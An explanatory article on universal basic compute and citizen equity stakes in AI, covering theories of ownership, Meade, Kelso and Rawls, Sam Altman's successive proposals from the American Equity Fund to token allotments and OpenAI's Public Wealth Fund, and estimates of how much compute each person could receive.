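# Universal basic compute and citizen equity stakes in AI

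## What does it mean to own a share of AI?

Universal basic compute and citizen equity stakes are two proposals for giving a whole population a part of the AI economy. Under universal basic compute, every person would get a regular allotment of AI computing capacity to use, sell or donate. A citizen equity stake is a claim on company shares, which citizens might hold directly or through a public fund. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has proposed versions of both. Most people live on wages, and the worry behind both proposals is that if AI comes to do most of the work, the money employers now spend on wages will go to the owners of AI companies and chips, and share ownership is spread far less evenly than the ability to work.

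AI may shift influence, as well as income, from workers to the people who control AI companies. Workers have leverage when an employer needs them, because they can bargain or quit. The people in charge of an AI company decide, within the law, what it builds, whom it serves and what it charges. A government could tax the owners and send everyone enough money to live on, but the same few people would still make these decisions. It therefore matters what "owning a share" would give people, and "own" can mean several different things.

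### Some terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, and it comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. AI companies measure and charge for the use of their models in tokens, which are small units of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.

A share is one of the equal parts into which a company divides its stock. Its holder receives a dividend when the company pays out some of its profit, and can usually sell the share. Shareholders normally elect the directors, the board that appoints the chief executive, approves the biggest decisions and sets the dividend. Some companies also issue non-voting shares, which offer similar financial returns but normally carry no vote. A state can create a public wealth fund, also called a sovereign wealth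 fund, to own assets for its population.

Suppose a government wants everyone to gain from a new data centre. It could tax the centre's profits and send each person $500 a year. People can spend the cash on anything, but it gives them no claim on the data centre, and the legislature can change the amount the next year. The government could instead require the operator to reserve chip time for each person. This use allotment is worth whatever its holder can do with the chip time or get in exchange for it, but the holder gains nothing extra if the operator has a very profitable year. Or the government could give people shares in the company that owns the centre. Shares rise and fall in value with the company's fortunes, last beyond the year, and may come with a vote.

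### The bundle of rights

Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of separable rights. In his classic 1961 essay "Ownership", the Oxford jurist Tony Honoré listed eleven elements. Harvard lecture notes from the Ames Foundation summarise the main ones as the rights to possess a thing, use it, manage it (decide who else may use it and how), take the income from it, and consume or destroy it. Honoré also included security, meaning that owners can expect to stay owners, and some burdens, such as creditors' power to seize the thing for a debt.

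In Social Europe's *Is It Meaningful To Talk About The Ownership Of Companies?*, the economist John Kay applies this list to the relation between shareholders and their company and finds that it meets two of the eleven tests, meets three in part and fails six. Shareholders who turn up at the company's premises will probably not get in. They have no better claim to its services than any other customer, so a citizen with shares in OpenAI would still have to pay for ChatGPT. They get only the dividends that the directors declare. England's Court of Appeal likewise ruled in 1948 that shareholders are not part owners of the company, and the House of Lords reaffirmed this in 2003. Kay and IPPR's *Who 'owns' a company?* both conclude that nobody really owns a public company.

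Kay seems to go a little too far in calling the shareholders' right to appoint the managers largely theoretical. That is fair for someone with a hundred shares in a giant company, but quite wrong for a founder with most of the votes. A person who can replace the board has much of what people want from ownership, even if the courts don't call it ownership.

A second list comes from the study of fishing grounds. In *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (1992), the political scientists Schlager and Ostrom separated five rights that people can hold over a shared resource: access (to enter it), withdrawal (to take things out, such as fish), management (to regulate how others use it and to improve it), exclusion (to decide who gets in) and alienation (to sell or lease the rights of management and exclusion). They distinguished the first two rights from the other three. People with access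 and withdrawal rights can act under the existing rules, while those with management or exclusion rights help write them.

Two of Schlager and Ostrom's fisheries show that being able to sell something is a poor guide to whether one has any say over it. Alaska's legislature limited entry to the state's salmon and herring fisheries in 1973, and a commission now decides how many permits each fishery will have. Fishers can sell their permits freely but cannot pledge them as collateral for a loan. Because they do not take part directly in making the rules, Schlager and Ostrom class them as mere "authorized users". Some of the AI plans would put people in much the same position by giving them a tradable allotment of compute. Fishers in the Ayvalik-Haylazli lagoon in Turkey have roughly the opposite rights. Their cooperative leases the lagoon from the state, admits only residents of three nearby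 villages, and patrols the boundary. Its members can manage the lagoon and exclude outsiders, but they cannot sell those rights.

Together, the two lists contain five rights that matter for AI: the rights to use it, take income from it, sell one's share, exclude others, and manage it.

### One company, two holders

For companies, the most important distinction is between income rights and control rights. Income rights entitle the holder to dividends, payouts or sale proceeds. Control rights let the holder decide how the company or its assets are used, for example by electing or removing directors.

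Imagine a company, Tarn Compute, with one data centre and 1,000 shares. Its founder holds 100 voting shares. A fund for the nearby town's 9,000 residents holds the other 900, which are non-voting. In a good year the directors pay out $1 million, of which the founder gets $100,000 and the town gets $900,000, or $100 for each resident. The town has nine-tenths of the financial stake in Tarn, but the founder has all the votes at the annual meeting and picks every director.

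The next year those directors keep the whole profit to buy more chips, and the town receives nothing, although its shares may be worth more later. They also sign a contract to run a face-recognition service that most residents dislike. The town can complain or sell its shares, but a buyer would get the same voteless shares and the founder would still pick the board.

The town has some protection as long as both classes of share earn the same dividend, because the founder cannot cut the town's dividend without cutting their own. But the founder can still take money out of the company in other ways, such as a large salary or a generous contract with another firm they own, so shareholders with a right to income but no control depend on the good behaviour of whoever has control.

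Control can also come without the income. The economist Meade (1964) showed this for Britain in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*. The state and other public authorities then managed about £21 billion of the nation's £50 billion of real property, or 42 per cent, but they also owed £28 billion of national debt. After subtracting the debt, the public's net ownership was minus 14 per cent of the nation's real property. Private lenders were, in effect, collecting the return on the mines and railways that ministers ran.

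### Meade, Kelso and Rawls

James Meade's lectures also give the clearest early statement of the problem that the AI plans address. He started from the idea that an efficient wage depends on how much one more worker would add to output, rather than on output per head. Automation could raise output per head while one more worker added less and less. Wages would then make up a shrinking share of national income, and the rest would go to the owners of property.

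How much this matters depends on how unevenly people hold property. Meade put it in a formula:

i = p(1 − q) + lq

Here q is the share of all personal income that comes from work, p is the richest group's share of property income, l is its share of earnings, and i is its share of all income. In Britain in 1959, the top 5 per cent by income received about 66 per cent of property income but only 17 per cent of earnings. With q at 85 per cent, roughly Meade's estimate, they received 24 per cent of all income. If automation cut q to 75 per cent, they would receive 29 per cent. Meade stopped there, but the same calculation gives 54 per cent with q at 25 per cent, and 66 per cent if wages vanished altogether. The group's share of all income rises even though its shares of property income and earnings stay the same, because earnings, which are distributed more equally, make up less of the total.

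Meade called the end state the "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise", with a few enormously rich owners and everyone else competing to be their butlers and kitchen maids. Of the four remedies he considered, high minimum wages would reduce employment. Taxing the rich to top up other people's incomes could make incomes more equal, but it would weaken incentives somewhat and leave property as concentrated as before. Meade objected to that concentration in itself, because owning property lets people live for a while without depending on an employer or a government office, and so defy either.

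He therefore preferred a mixture of the remaining two. In a property-owning democracy, private wealth would be spread about equally among citizens. In what he called a socialist state, the public would own the wealth and pay everyone an equal "social dividend" from the profits. Citizens could receive the same income either way, but private property would also give them security, since someone with £1,000 a year and £10,000 of property is better off than someone with the same income and no property.

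The social dividend was already an old idea of Meade's. Van Trier, in *From James Meade's 'Social Dividend' to 'State Bonus'*, traces it to a 1935 paper on economic policy for a future Labour government, which stayed unpublished until 1988. In it, Meade proposed that the state gradually acquire property free of debt and distribute part of the return. His 1936 textbook specified an equal payment to all members of the community, which the government could also raise in a slump to encourage spending. These two purposes fit together awkwardly, because a payment that rises and falls with the business cycle is a weak guarantee of income.

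Meade doubted that a one-off levy on capital could achieve the transition. People would keep saving only if they believed the state would never repeat the levy. To convince them, the first levy would have to be big enough to make a second unnecessary, and one that big would be extremely difficult to carry out. He favoured running budget surpluses year after year and using them to pay off debt or buy income-earning assets.

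Meade generally wanted the state to own shares in companies without running them. Under his scheme, which he called "Topsy Turvy Nationalization" according to an article in openDemocracy, the state would own a portfolio across the economy and pass the return to citizens. *James Meade, public ownership, and the idea of a citizens' trust* (O'Neill and White, 2019) also describes him as sceptical of state management but keen on state ownership. O'Neill's work at the University of York compares the institutions Meade envisaged to the oil-funded public funds of Alaska and Norway. Even in the property-owning democracy, Meade expected investment trusts to pool people's small holdings and specialists to choose the investments. He therefore hoped property would give people the power to say no to a boss or an official, rather than a vote on what companies do.

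Louis Kelso, an American lawyer, wanted to spread capital through credit instead of taxes. *The New Capitalists* (1961), which he wrote with the philosopher Mortimer Adler, proposed a Capital Diffusion Insurance Corporation to guarantee bank loans for buying newly issued stock, much as the Federal Housing Administration insures American mortgages. A household with no savings could borrow to buy shares, repay the bank out of the dividends and then own the shares outright. As machines took over its members' work, the household would live on dividends. The plan takes nothing from existing owners, which made it attractive to people who disliked the welfare state. But the dividends have to exceed the interest, and if they don't, the insurer has to pay.

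The philosopher John Rawls took over Meade's phrase "property-owning democracy" and gave it a more political purpose. Rawls thought a capitalist welfare state could guarantee everyone a decent minimum and still be unjust, because a few people will control the economy and much of political life so long as they own most of the capital. He wanted to secure the "fair value of the political liberties", which means roughly that equally able and motivated citizens should have about the same chance of influencing government whatever their wealth. Dispersing capital was partly a means to that. A non-voting stake might help by leaving the rich with less money to spend on politics, but it would do little to spread control of the economy, as the example of the residents near Tarn Compute illustrates.

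### Three tests for any plan

Owning a share may include the right to use it, draw income from it, sell it, give it away or borrow against it. More freedom is not always better for the holder. Someone who is allowed to sell a share can raise cash in an emergency, but could have nothing left a year later.

*Who can take it away?* A legislature can repeal a cash payment or a compute allotment. Creditors may be able to seize a share, unless the law makes it inalienable, meaning the holder may not sell or pledge it. A company can also shrink a holder's stake by issuing new shares. If Tarn's directors issue another 1,000 shares to an outside investor, the town's stake drops from 90 per cent to 45 per cent. If the investor pays less than the shares are worth, the town's stake also loses value.

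*Whose decisions can it change?* A vote for directors matters only if the holder, alone or with others, has enough votes to affect the result. When a public fund holds the shares, its managers or a minister may cast the votes, or citizens may decide how the fund votes, which is called pass-through voting. The town near Tarn would fail this test under any of these arrangements because its 900 shares carry no votes.

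## What has Sam Altman proposed since 2021?

Since 2021, Sam Altman has suggested giving people company shares, a portion of computing power, a yearly allotment of tokens and payouts from a public fund. None is a finished plan, and he has tended to introduce them as conversation starters or "strange-sounding" ideas. The earliest proposal is still the most detailed and the only one to include a tax rate and a dollar figure.

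### The American Equity Fund

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) started from much the same worry as Meade and expected AI to push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero. He thought income taxes had never dealt with inequality very well and would then work much worse. He expected companies and land to make up most of the wealth, so he proposed taxing them instead and using the proceeds to make every citizen an owner.

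Altman's American Equity Fund would collect two annual taxes. Companies above a valuation he did not specify would pay 2.5 per cent of their market value in shares, and owners of private land would pay 2.5 per cent of its value in dollars. The fund would distribute the shares and dollars to every citizen over 18, who could spend the money on anything.

A company could pay a levy in shares without spending any cash. A firm with 1,000 shares would issue about 26 new ones to the fund, which would then hold 2.5 per cent of the firm. Existing shareholders would bear the cost because their stakes would shrink. Altman preferred this to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them abroad. He also wanted citizens and investors to gain together when share prices rise, though he conceded that the government would have to balance this aim against protecting the environment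 and human rights.

### Where the $13,500 comes from

Altman estimated that after ten years each adult would receive about $13,500 a year. He put the value of American companies in 2021 at about $50 trillion and private land at about $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double in a decade, and that the new levies would knock 15 per cent off the total. With 250 million adults, that gives:

0.025 × 0.85 × ($100 trillion + $60 trillion) ÷ 250 million = $13,600

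Altman seems to have rounded this total down. About $8,500 of it would come from companies in shares and $5,100 from land in cash, so anyone who needed the full amount to live on would have to sell shares every year. Without the doubling, the total would be $6,800.

Some of Altman's assumptions are generous. He applied the levy to the value of all companies, although he meant to exempt the smaller ones. He also wanted to phase the levies in, reaching the full 2.5 per cent only once GDP had grown by 50 per cent, and he noted that the previous 50 per cent of growth had taken 13 years. At that pace nobody would get the full payment within the decade, but he was counting on AI to speed up growth.

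The 15 per cent fall in prices is probably the weakest part, because Altman called it a reasonable assumption but did not derive it. Suppose a share costs $100 and pays $4 a year, and investors want a 4 per cent return on top of any growth. Once the levy starts, dilution takes 2.5 per cent of the share's value each year. Investors who still want 4 per cent will pay only the price P at which 4 − 0.025P = 0.04P, which is about $62, a fall of 38 per cent. For the price to fall only 15 per cent, a $100 share would have to pay about $14 a year, far more than most large companies pay.

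Prices would fall less if investors accepted a lower return, which they might do because the levies would also apply to so many other American assets. But if companies and land both lost 38 per cent of their value, the yearly payment would be just under $10,000.

### Selling, pledging and voting

Altman wanted to ban people from selling, pledging or borrowing against their future payouts, because he thought the fund would otherwise fail to spread wealth over time. People could apparently still sell shares they had already received. Someone who sold their shares every year would keep receiving new ones but would never build up a holding.

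He also proposed a constitutional amendment that would set a range for the levies, so that voters could not keep raising their own payments. The range would presumably have a floor as well as a ceiling, which would make the payments much harder to repeal than an ordinary cash benefit. The amendment might also ease Meade's worry that people will stop saving if they expect the state to take more later.

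Companies would try to avoid the levy. To catch those that moved abroad, Altman suggested a test based on how much of their revenue came from America. Private companies with more than $1 billion in revenue could let the levy build up for a limited number of years until they listed on a stock exchange, or eventually settle it in cash. He thought a bigger problem was the incentive to pay money out to shareholders instead of investing it in growth, since cash that has left a company no longer counts towards its market value. Land is hard to value because most plots rarely change hands. Altman suggested that either federal assessors or the local governments that already value land for property tax could do the job, and that they revalue the whole area whenever too many sale prices strayed from the estimates.

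Altman did not say whether the citizens' shares would carry votes. This would matter a great deal over time because the levy repeats every year. A taxed company's original owners would hold about 78 per cent of it after ten years and slightly less than half after 28. If citizens kept their shares and those shares carried ordinary votes, citizens could eventually outvote the original owners of many of America's largest companies. With non-voting shares, they would be in the same position as the town near Tarn Compute, however large their stake became.

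### From shares to computing power

By 2024 Altman was talking about giving people AI itself. In an interview early that year (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sam Altman*), he predicted that compute would be "the currency of the future" and perhaps the world's most precious commodity. If he is right, giving people compute would be somewhat like giving them money.

On the All-In podcast in May 2024, Altman wondered whether the future might look more like "universal basic compute" than universal basic income. As Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* reports, he imagined everybody getting a slice of the compute of GPT-7, then a hypothetical future model. They could use, resell or donate it, and Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* gives cancer research as his example of a cause to donate it to.

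Altman added that people would then own "part of the productivity". That seems exaggerated, because a slice of compute carries no claim on OpenAI's profits. It also wouldn't give its holder a say over how OpenAI trains GPT-7 or which requests the model refuses, so the holder would be in much the same position as the Alaskan fishers.

Altman returned to the idea in *Three Observations*, a blog post of February 2025. He wrote that he was open to giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", because the balance of power between capital and labour could easily go wrong and might need early intervention. In the same sentence, he offered the alternative of making AI so cheap that everyone could use plenty of it anyway. He wrote that the cost of a given level of AI was falling about tenfold every year, and that the price per token had fallen about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in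 mid-2024.

Those figures are a problem for anyone who hopes to live by reselling an allotment. Suppose an allotment covers a fixed amount of work from a given model, and that work costs $1,000 today. On Altman's trend, it will cost $100 next year and $10 the year after. The holder can still use the allotment but can't sell it for much. A fixed percentage of the world's computing capacity might hold its value better, because the holder would get more compute as companies built more data centres.

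Cheap AI also leaves the original problem largely unsolved. It helps people as customers, but someone who has lost a wage to AI needs money for rent. Altman himself expected the price of land to rise, perhaps dramatically, while most other things got cheaper. Still, he has not ruled out cheap AI as an option. In a March 2026 speech (Rev, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*), he said that OpenAI wanted to make intelligence "too cheap to meter". He borrowed the slogan from the energy industry and admitted that it hadn't quite worked there.

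### A billion tokens each

Altman gave figures for the compute idea in July 2025, in an interview with the comedian Theo Von. *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* (Harvey, 2025) reports that he described two possible futures. Powerful AI might be free and make everyone far more productive, or its value might go to the people who own it, in which case society would need a new way of sharing wealth.

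Altman no longer wanted people to receive a monthly cheque if AI does everything. Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything* quotes him as doubting that this would be good for them. He wanted people to own a share of whatever AI creates, so that they would feel part of something that grows in value, and he called this "universal basic wealth".

Altman's "crazy idea" for bringing it about, as Moneywise reports it, was to divide up the world's AI output. If AI systems produced 20 quintillion tokens a year, 12 quintillion would go to the ordinary market. The other 8 quintillion would go in equal parts to the world's 8 billion people, who could use their tokens, sell them or pool them for a joint project. Altman said this came to a trillion tokens each, but Moneywise points out that it comes to a billion.

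The slip doesn't affect the principle that 40 per cent of all AI output would be shared equally. Companies could sell the other 60 per cent themselves, and collecting the public's share worldwide would presumably take an agreement among governments. Each person's allotment would be a percentage of output, so it would grow as AI production grew. That makes it closer to a right to income than a share of one model's compute would be. But receiving tokens would not give people a share of the data centres, and the companies would still choose which models to build.

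### The cash experiment

While Altman was making these proposals, researchers were testing the simpler idea of giving people cash. In 2020, the non-profit OpenResearch began a trial with 3,000 low-income Americans. It gave 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions, and paid the other 2,000, the comparison group, $50 a month. Altman contributed $14 million, according to Yahoo Finance's *Sam Altman Put $14M Into Studying Universal Basic Income* (2026). That was well short of the total cost, since the payments alone add up to almost $40 million.

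Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that people who received $1,000 a month worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group. Excluding the payments, their income was about $1,500 a year lower. The trial paid them $11,400 a year more than it paid the comparison group, so their total income was still almost $10,000 higher. Their leisure time increased more than any other use of their time, and on average they did not move into better jobs.

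Yahoo Finance reported more hopeful accounts from participants. Some went back to school or pursued certificates, and one woman accepted a temporary pay cut for a job with better prospects. But Vivalt and colleagues found no significant increase in education or training across the whole group, although younger participants may have studied more.

The trial's $12,000 a year is close to the $13,500 that Altman had projected for the American Equity Fund, so the trial gives a rough idea of how people might respond to that much money. It is a poor guide to how they would respond to ownership, because the participants had no asset that could grow or that they could sell, and they knew the payments would stop after three years. They also lived in an economy that still needed their work, which Altman expects AI to change.

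### Collective ownership

At the end of April 2026, Altman told Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, that he no longer believed in universal basic income as much as he once had. JBizNews' *Sam Altman Put $14M Into Studying Universal Basic Income* reports that he was now much more interested in "collective ownership". A fixed cash payment would not rise with the gains from AI. Altman still thought such a payment could be useful, but he argued, in remarks reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*, that people will need "a collective alignment around shared gains" when AI upsets the balance between labour and capital.

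JBizNews calls this a notable shift, but it looks smaller given that Altman had told Von nine months earlier that he disliked the monthly cheque, and had already wanted every citizen to be an owner in his 2021 essay. The word "collective" is newer, since in 2021 he proposed putting the shares into each citizen's own account.

### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

A few weeks before that interview, OpenAI published a policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), that gives some idea of what collective ownership might mean. One of its ideas is a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings, including people who own no shares today. OpenAI describes the paper's ideas as "early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000 to people who want to develop them. By June the company had received more than 400 responses.

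OpenAI does not say who would pay for the fund. Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes the company proposing that policymakers and AI companies work out together how best to "seed" it, meaning to provide its first money or shares. Fortune (2026) describes a fund that AI companies would partly seed themselves, but in the quoted passage OpenAI offers only to help decide how to seed it, not to contribute. Gardels suggests using Altman's earlier proposal for a levy of 2.5 per cent in shares, which would work as a source of funding, but OpenAI does not adopt it in the passage.

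The fund could buy a diversified mix of long-term assets, covering both AI companies and the many other firms that use AI. This would suit the people it is meant to support, because nobody knows whether the profits from AI will stay with the developers or go to the businesses that use their models, and a broad fund would gain either way. But the more widely the fund spreads its money, the less of each company it can buy. A fund that invested only in three AI developers might be able to influence them, while one that owned a little of everything would probably have to accept the decisions of company boards.

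OpenAI suggests that the fund's returns "could" go directly to citizens, but it sets no amount or timetable. It also doesn't specify who would manage the fund, appoint the managers, or vote on the shares. Altman's 2021 proposal, the American Equity Fund, would have given people actual shares, which they could keep or sell and which might have come with votes. Under the 2026 proposal, the fund would instead hold the assets, and citizens would get at most a payout. They could influence the companies only through whoever ran the fund.

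According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, OpenAI warns in the same paper that the gains could end up with "a small number of firms like OpenAI". It wants employees to have a formal role in deciding how their employers use AI, and the public to have structured ways of influencing how models behave. It also calls for safeguards to stop insiders at AI companies from quietly using the technology to gain power. But it does not connect any of these measures to the fund, so people's "stake" would bring them money without any say over AI.

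Not much remains of universal basic compute in the paper either. OpenAI compares access to AI with literacy and electricity, and wants free or low-cost options to be widely available. That would help people who could not otherwise afford AI, but it is a public service rather than an allotment they could sell or give away.

Altman was also pursuing a more direct form of public ownership. He first pitched a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, around the time he was writing about compute budgets. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was discussing a 5 per cent stake.

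## How would a personal share of computing power work?

Sam Altman has never worked out universal basic compute in any detail, but he hasn't dropped it. In 2026 he said the collective ownership he now favours "could be in compute or in equities or something else", as Weeks reports in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*. A government handing out compute would have to choose a unit, because an hour on a chip, a million tokens and a percentage of the world's capacity behave very differently as the technology improves. It would also need rules for resale and a way to make the companies that run the chips honour people's shares.

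### How much is there per person?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measures compute in H100-equivalents in its *AI Chip Sales* database. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. A newer chip that can do 2.3 times as many calculations per second counts as 2.3 H100s.

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and roughly 16 million of them were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the world's 8.2 billion people shared the running chips equally, each person would get:

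16 million × 1,440 minutes ÷ 8.2 billion = 2.8 minutes a day

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts the H100's speed at about 2,000 trillion calculations a second. Nvidia's newer GB200 can do about 5,000 trillion, so the daily share is just over a minute of computing on a GB200.

The value of each person's share can be roughly estimated from what AI companies pay for computing power. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on renting compute in 2025, while its capacity rose from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That suggests a price of around $2 for an hour on an H100. Each person's share adds up to 17 hours a year, so it would be worth about $34. Anthropic has since agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of a second one. Even if the whole payment were for the first data centre, the price would be $5.70 an hour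 and a person's share would still be worth less than $100 a year.

The total has grown since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, each person's share would reach about seven H100-minutes a day by the end of 2026. Rental prices had also risen about 30 per cent by May, so the share might now bring in $115 a year. But these figures are based on dividing up every AI chip on Earth, which would leave nothing for the businesses that already use them. If the public got 40 per cent, as in Altman's token proposal, each person would receive about $46.

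A national scheme could look very different, because about 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If Americans had divided that share of the world's running chips equally at the end of 2025, each would have had 49 H100-minutes a day, worth almost $600 a year. If OpenAI had divided its entire capacity among everyone in the world, each person would have received 18 H100-seconds a day, worth less than $4 a year, and OpenAI would have had no chips left to train its next model.

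Someone who only asks a chatbot occasional questions could do quite a lot with an equal share of the world's compute, but a heavy user could not. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Meta employees each use about a million tokens of AI output per day, mostly in work where the model also has to read a lot of material. For that kind of work, Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could have supplied each person on Earth with about 1.9 million output tokens a month at the end of 2025. The average Meta employee would use that up in two days. Those chips made up roughly 40 per cent of world capacity, so a monthly share of all the world's chips might last that employee five days.

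### Chip-hours, tokens or a fraction of the total

A scheme that gives each person $100 of compute this year could define next year's allotment as 50 hours on an H100, a number of tokens from a named model, or a fixed fraction of the world's capacity. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. AI chips have historically become only about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so most of that fall must come from other sources, such as more efficient models and software.

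The table applies these rates for one year. It assumes that the cost of renting an H100 falls as newer chips get more cost-effective, that world capacity grows 2.6-fold, and that the holder of chip time can switch to more efficient models as they come out.

| Allotment | A year later | Resale value | Work it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 chip-hours | 50 chip-hours | $77 | 10 times as much |
| Tokens from a named model | Same number of tokens | $8 | Same amount |
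| Fixed fraction of capacity | 130 chip-hours | $200 | 26 times as much |

Tokens from a named model are the worst of these for anyone who wants an income, as Altman's price figures implied. After three years, the $100 allotment would sell for about five cents. How fast the price falls depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year for one mathematics test and 3.2-fold for another. At the slower rate, $100 of tokens would still be worth $31 after a year. The company will also want to retire the model eventually, so holders would need a right to exchange their old tokens for new ones.

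The amount of computing needed to produce a token depends on how much text the model has to read first. Epoch AI calculated that the world's GB200s and GB300s could produce 20 billion output tokens a second if every request included 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if every request included 128,000. A scheme that counted only output would let someone who fed in whole books use 40 times as much compute as someone who sent the shorter requests with the same allowance, so it would have to count input too.

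Chip-hours hold their value better, though they are less predictable than the table suggests. Rents rose in 2026, and at that rate the 50 hours would have been worth $130 after a year. Chips also wear out. Epoch AI expects them to last several years but notes that the exact figure is controversial. The scheme would therefore have to convert hours on old chips into hours on new ones. H100-equivalents could set the exchange rate, but they measure only a chip's peak calculation speed, and real performance also depends on its memory and its links to other chips. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year when capacity in H100-equivalents grew 2.6-fold. An operator could exploit such gaps by giving the public the chips whose ratings most overstate their real performance.

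A fixed fraction is probably what Altman has in mind when he talks about owning part of something that grows, but it is also the hardest of the three units to administer. It requires measuring the world's compute, and in most of Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales, the top of the error range is about twice the bottom. Chip owners who had to give up a percentage of their chips would have a reason to underreport them. Growth can also slow. Epoch AI reports that the new capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since.

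Altman's token proposal is a plan of this kind. It would have given each person a billion tokens a year, far more than the industry could have supplied. AI providers were processing about 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter in early 2026, including users' input, according to an estimate from the newsletter Exponential View cited by Epoch AI. The public's 40 per cent of that comes to about 8 million tokens per person per year. But the total has been growing roughly tenfold a year, and at that rate each person's share would reach Altman's figure in about two years.

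### Storage and resale

Nobody can save up computing time. A chip that sits idle on Monday runs no faster on Tuesday, so the unused minutes are lost. People could save vouchers for compute, but if everyone kept a month's vouchers and redeemed them on the same day, operators would need 30 times their normal capacity. The vouchers would have to expire, or buy less at busy times. People can still store what they make with the compute, such as a finished program.

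People would also waste most of a chip if they used it alone. For each new token, the chips have to read through the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, but one reading can serve many users at once. Simplified formulas from Epoch AI imply that a rack of 72 GB200s running Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, would produce about 1,150 tokens a second for a single user and about 670,000 for 869 users together. So in practice an operator would process everyone's requests together and record what each person used, rather than give each person time alone on a chip.

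Many people would rather have money than computing power. Individual allotments are too small to interest large buyers, so brokers would probably buy them, bundle them into blocks of thousands of chips and sell the blocks to AI companies. A wholesale market for computing power already exists. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and SpaceX, which develops AI models itself, rents data-centre capacity to its rivals Anthropic and Google.

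Companies that bought people's shares would often be buying back capacity that the scheme had taken from them or their suppliers. Resale wouldn't increase the supply of chips. Whoever provided the public's share would lose the rent on it and still have to pay for the electricity, so the scheme would act as a tax on data centres, and a high rate would discourage companies from building them. If an operator expected most people to sell their shares, it could more simply keep the compute and pay people directly.

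In the standard economic comparison of cash with benefits in kind, such as food or housing, a benefit that people can sell freely is worth its market price to them, minus the cost of selling it. It is worth at most the market price if they can't sell it. *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind* (Janet Currie and Firouz Gahvari, 2008) reviews the research.

Someone who already pays $240 a year for a chatbot can use $34 of compute to cut that bill by $34, so the compute is as good as cash even if they may not sell it. For someone who would have spent only $5 of an extra $34 on AI, the same compute is worth more than $5 but less than $34. Light users therefore lose the most from a ban on resale, and they are likely to include many of the poorest people in the scheme.

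Governments still provide many benefits in kind. Currie and Gahvari concluded that one of the main reasons is paternalism, meaning that the people who pay for a benefit want a say in what recipients consume. A ban on resale would make sense if a government had a good reason to want everyone to use AI, as it does for wanting every child to attend school.

### What the operator controls

A person with a compute allotment has to use it on machines that somebody else owns, and has few other owners to switch to if they are dissatisfied. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An operator can close someone's account, forbid certain uses, slow the service down, or replace the model with a cheaper one without telling the user.

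*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes compute as "excludable", meaning that whoever runs the chips can stop people from using them. It cites this as one reason for governments to regulate AI through compute. The same property would let an operator shut out an individual citizen. If OpenAI ran the scheme, citizens would depend both on OpenAI and on the companies that rent it chips, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

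The choice of unit also affects how much control holders have over a model's behavior. Tokens from a named model come with that model's rules about what it will and won't do. A holder of chip-hours could run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and change how it behaves. The holder would give up little quality, because the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Holders would still depend on some well-funded developer to keep publishing its weights. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) makes a similar point, that open weights let outsiders inspect a model but the real constraint is the compute needed to train one.

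A law could give holders more security by requiring operators to run any lawful program and to give notice and a hearing before closing an account. It could also let people move their allotment to a competitor, as many countries let them do with phone numbers. These would be valuable rights, and people who depend on free chatbots today have few of them. But the operator would still decide which data centres to build and whom else to serve.

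Weeks worries that privately run schemes of this kind would replace democratic citizenship with dependence on companies. That seems right for a scheme in which a company sets the allotment and can change it at will, but less convincing for one that a legislature has set up, where people would have a legal claim against the operator. TechSpot expects universal basic compute to attract close scrutiny either way, partly because Altman's other project for an AI economy, Worldcoin, ran into trouble with regulators over its iris scans.

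### Pooling

One person's 2.8 minutes of H100 time a day is only about a five-hundredth of the chip's daily capacity, but people could combine their shares. About 93,000 people, the population of a large town, could together run one rack of 72 GB200s all day. After correcting for real-world inefficiencies, Epoch AI estimates that such a rack can produce about 400,000 tokens a second when requests are short, or a little over four tokens a second for each resident. The town could use the rack to run an open-weight model under its own rules, for its schools or its local newspaper.

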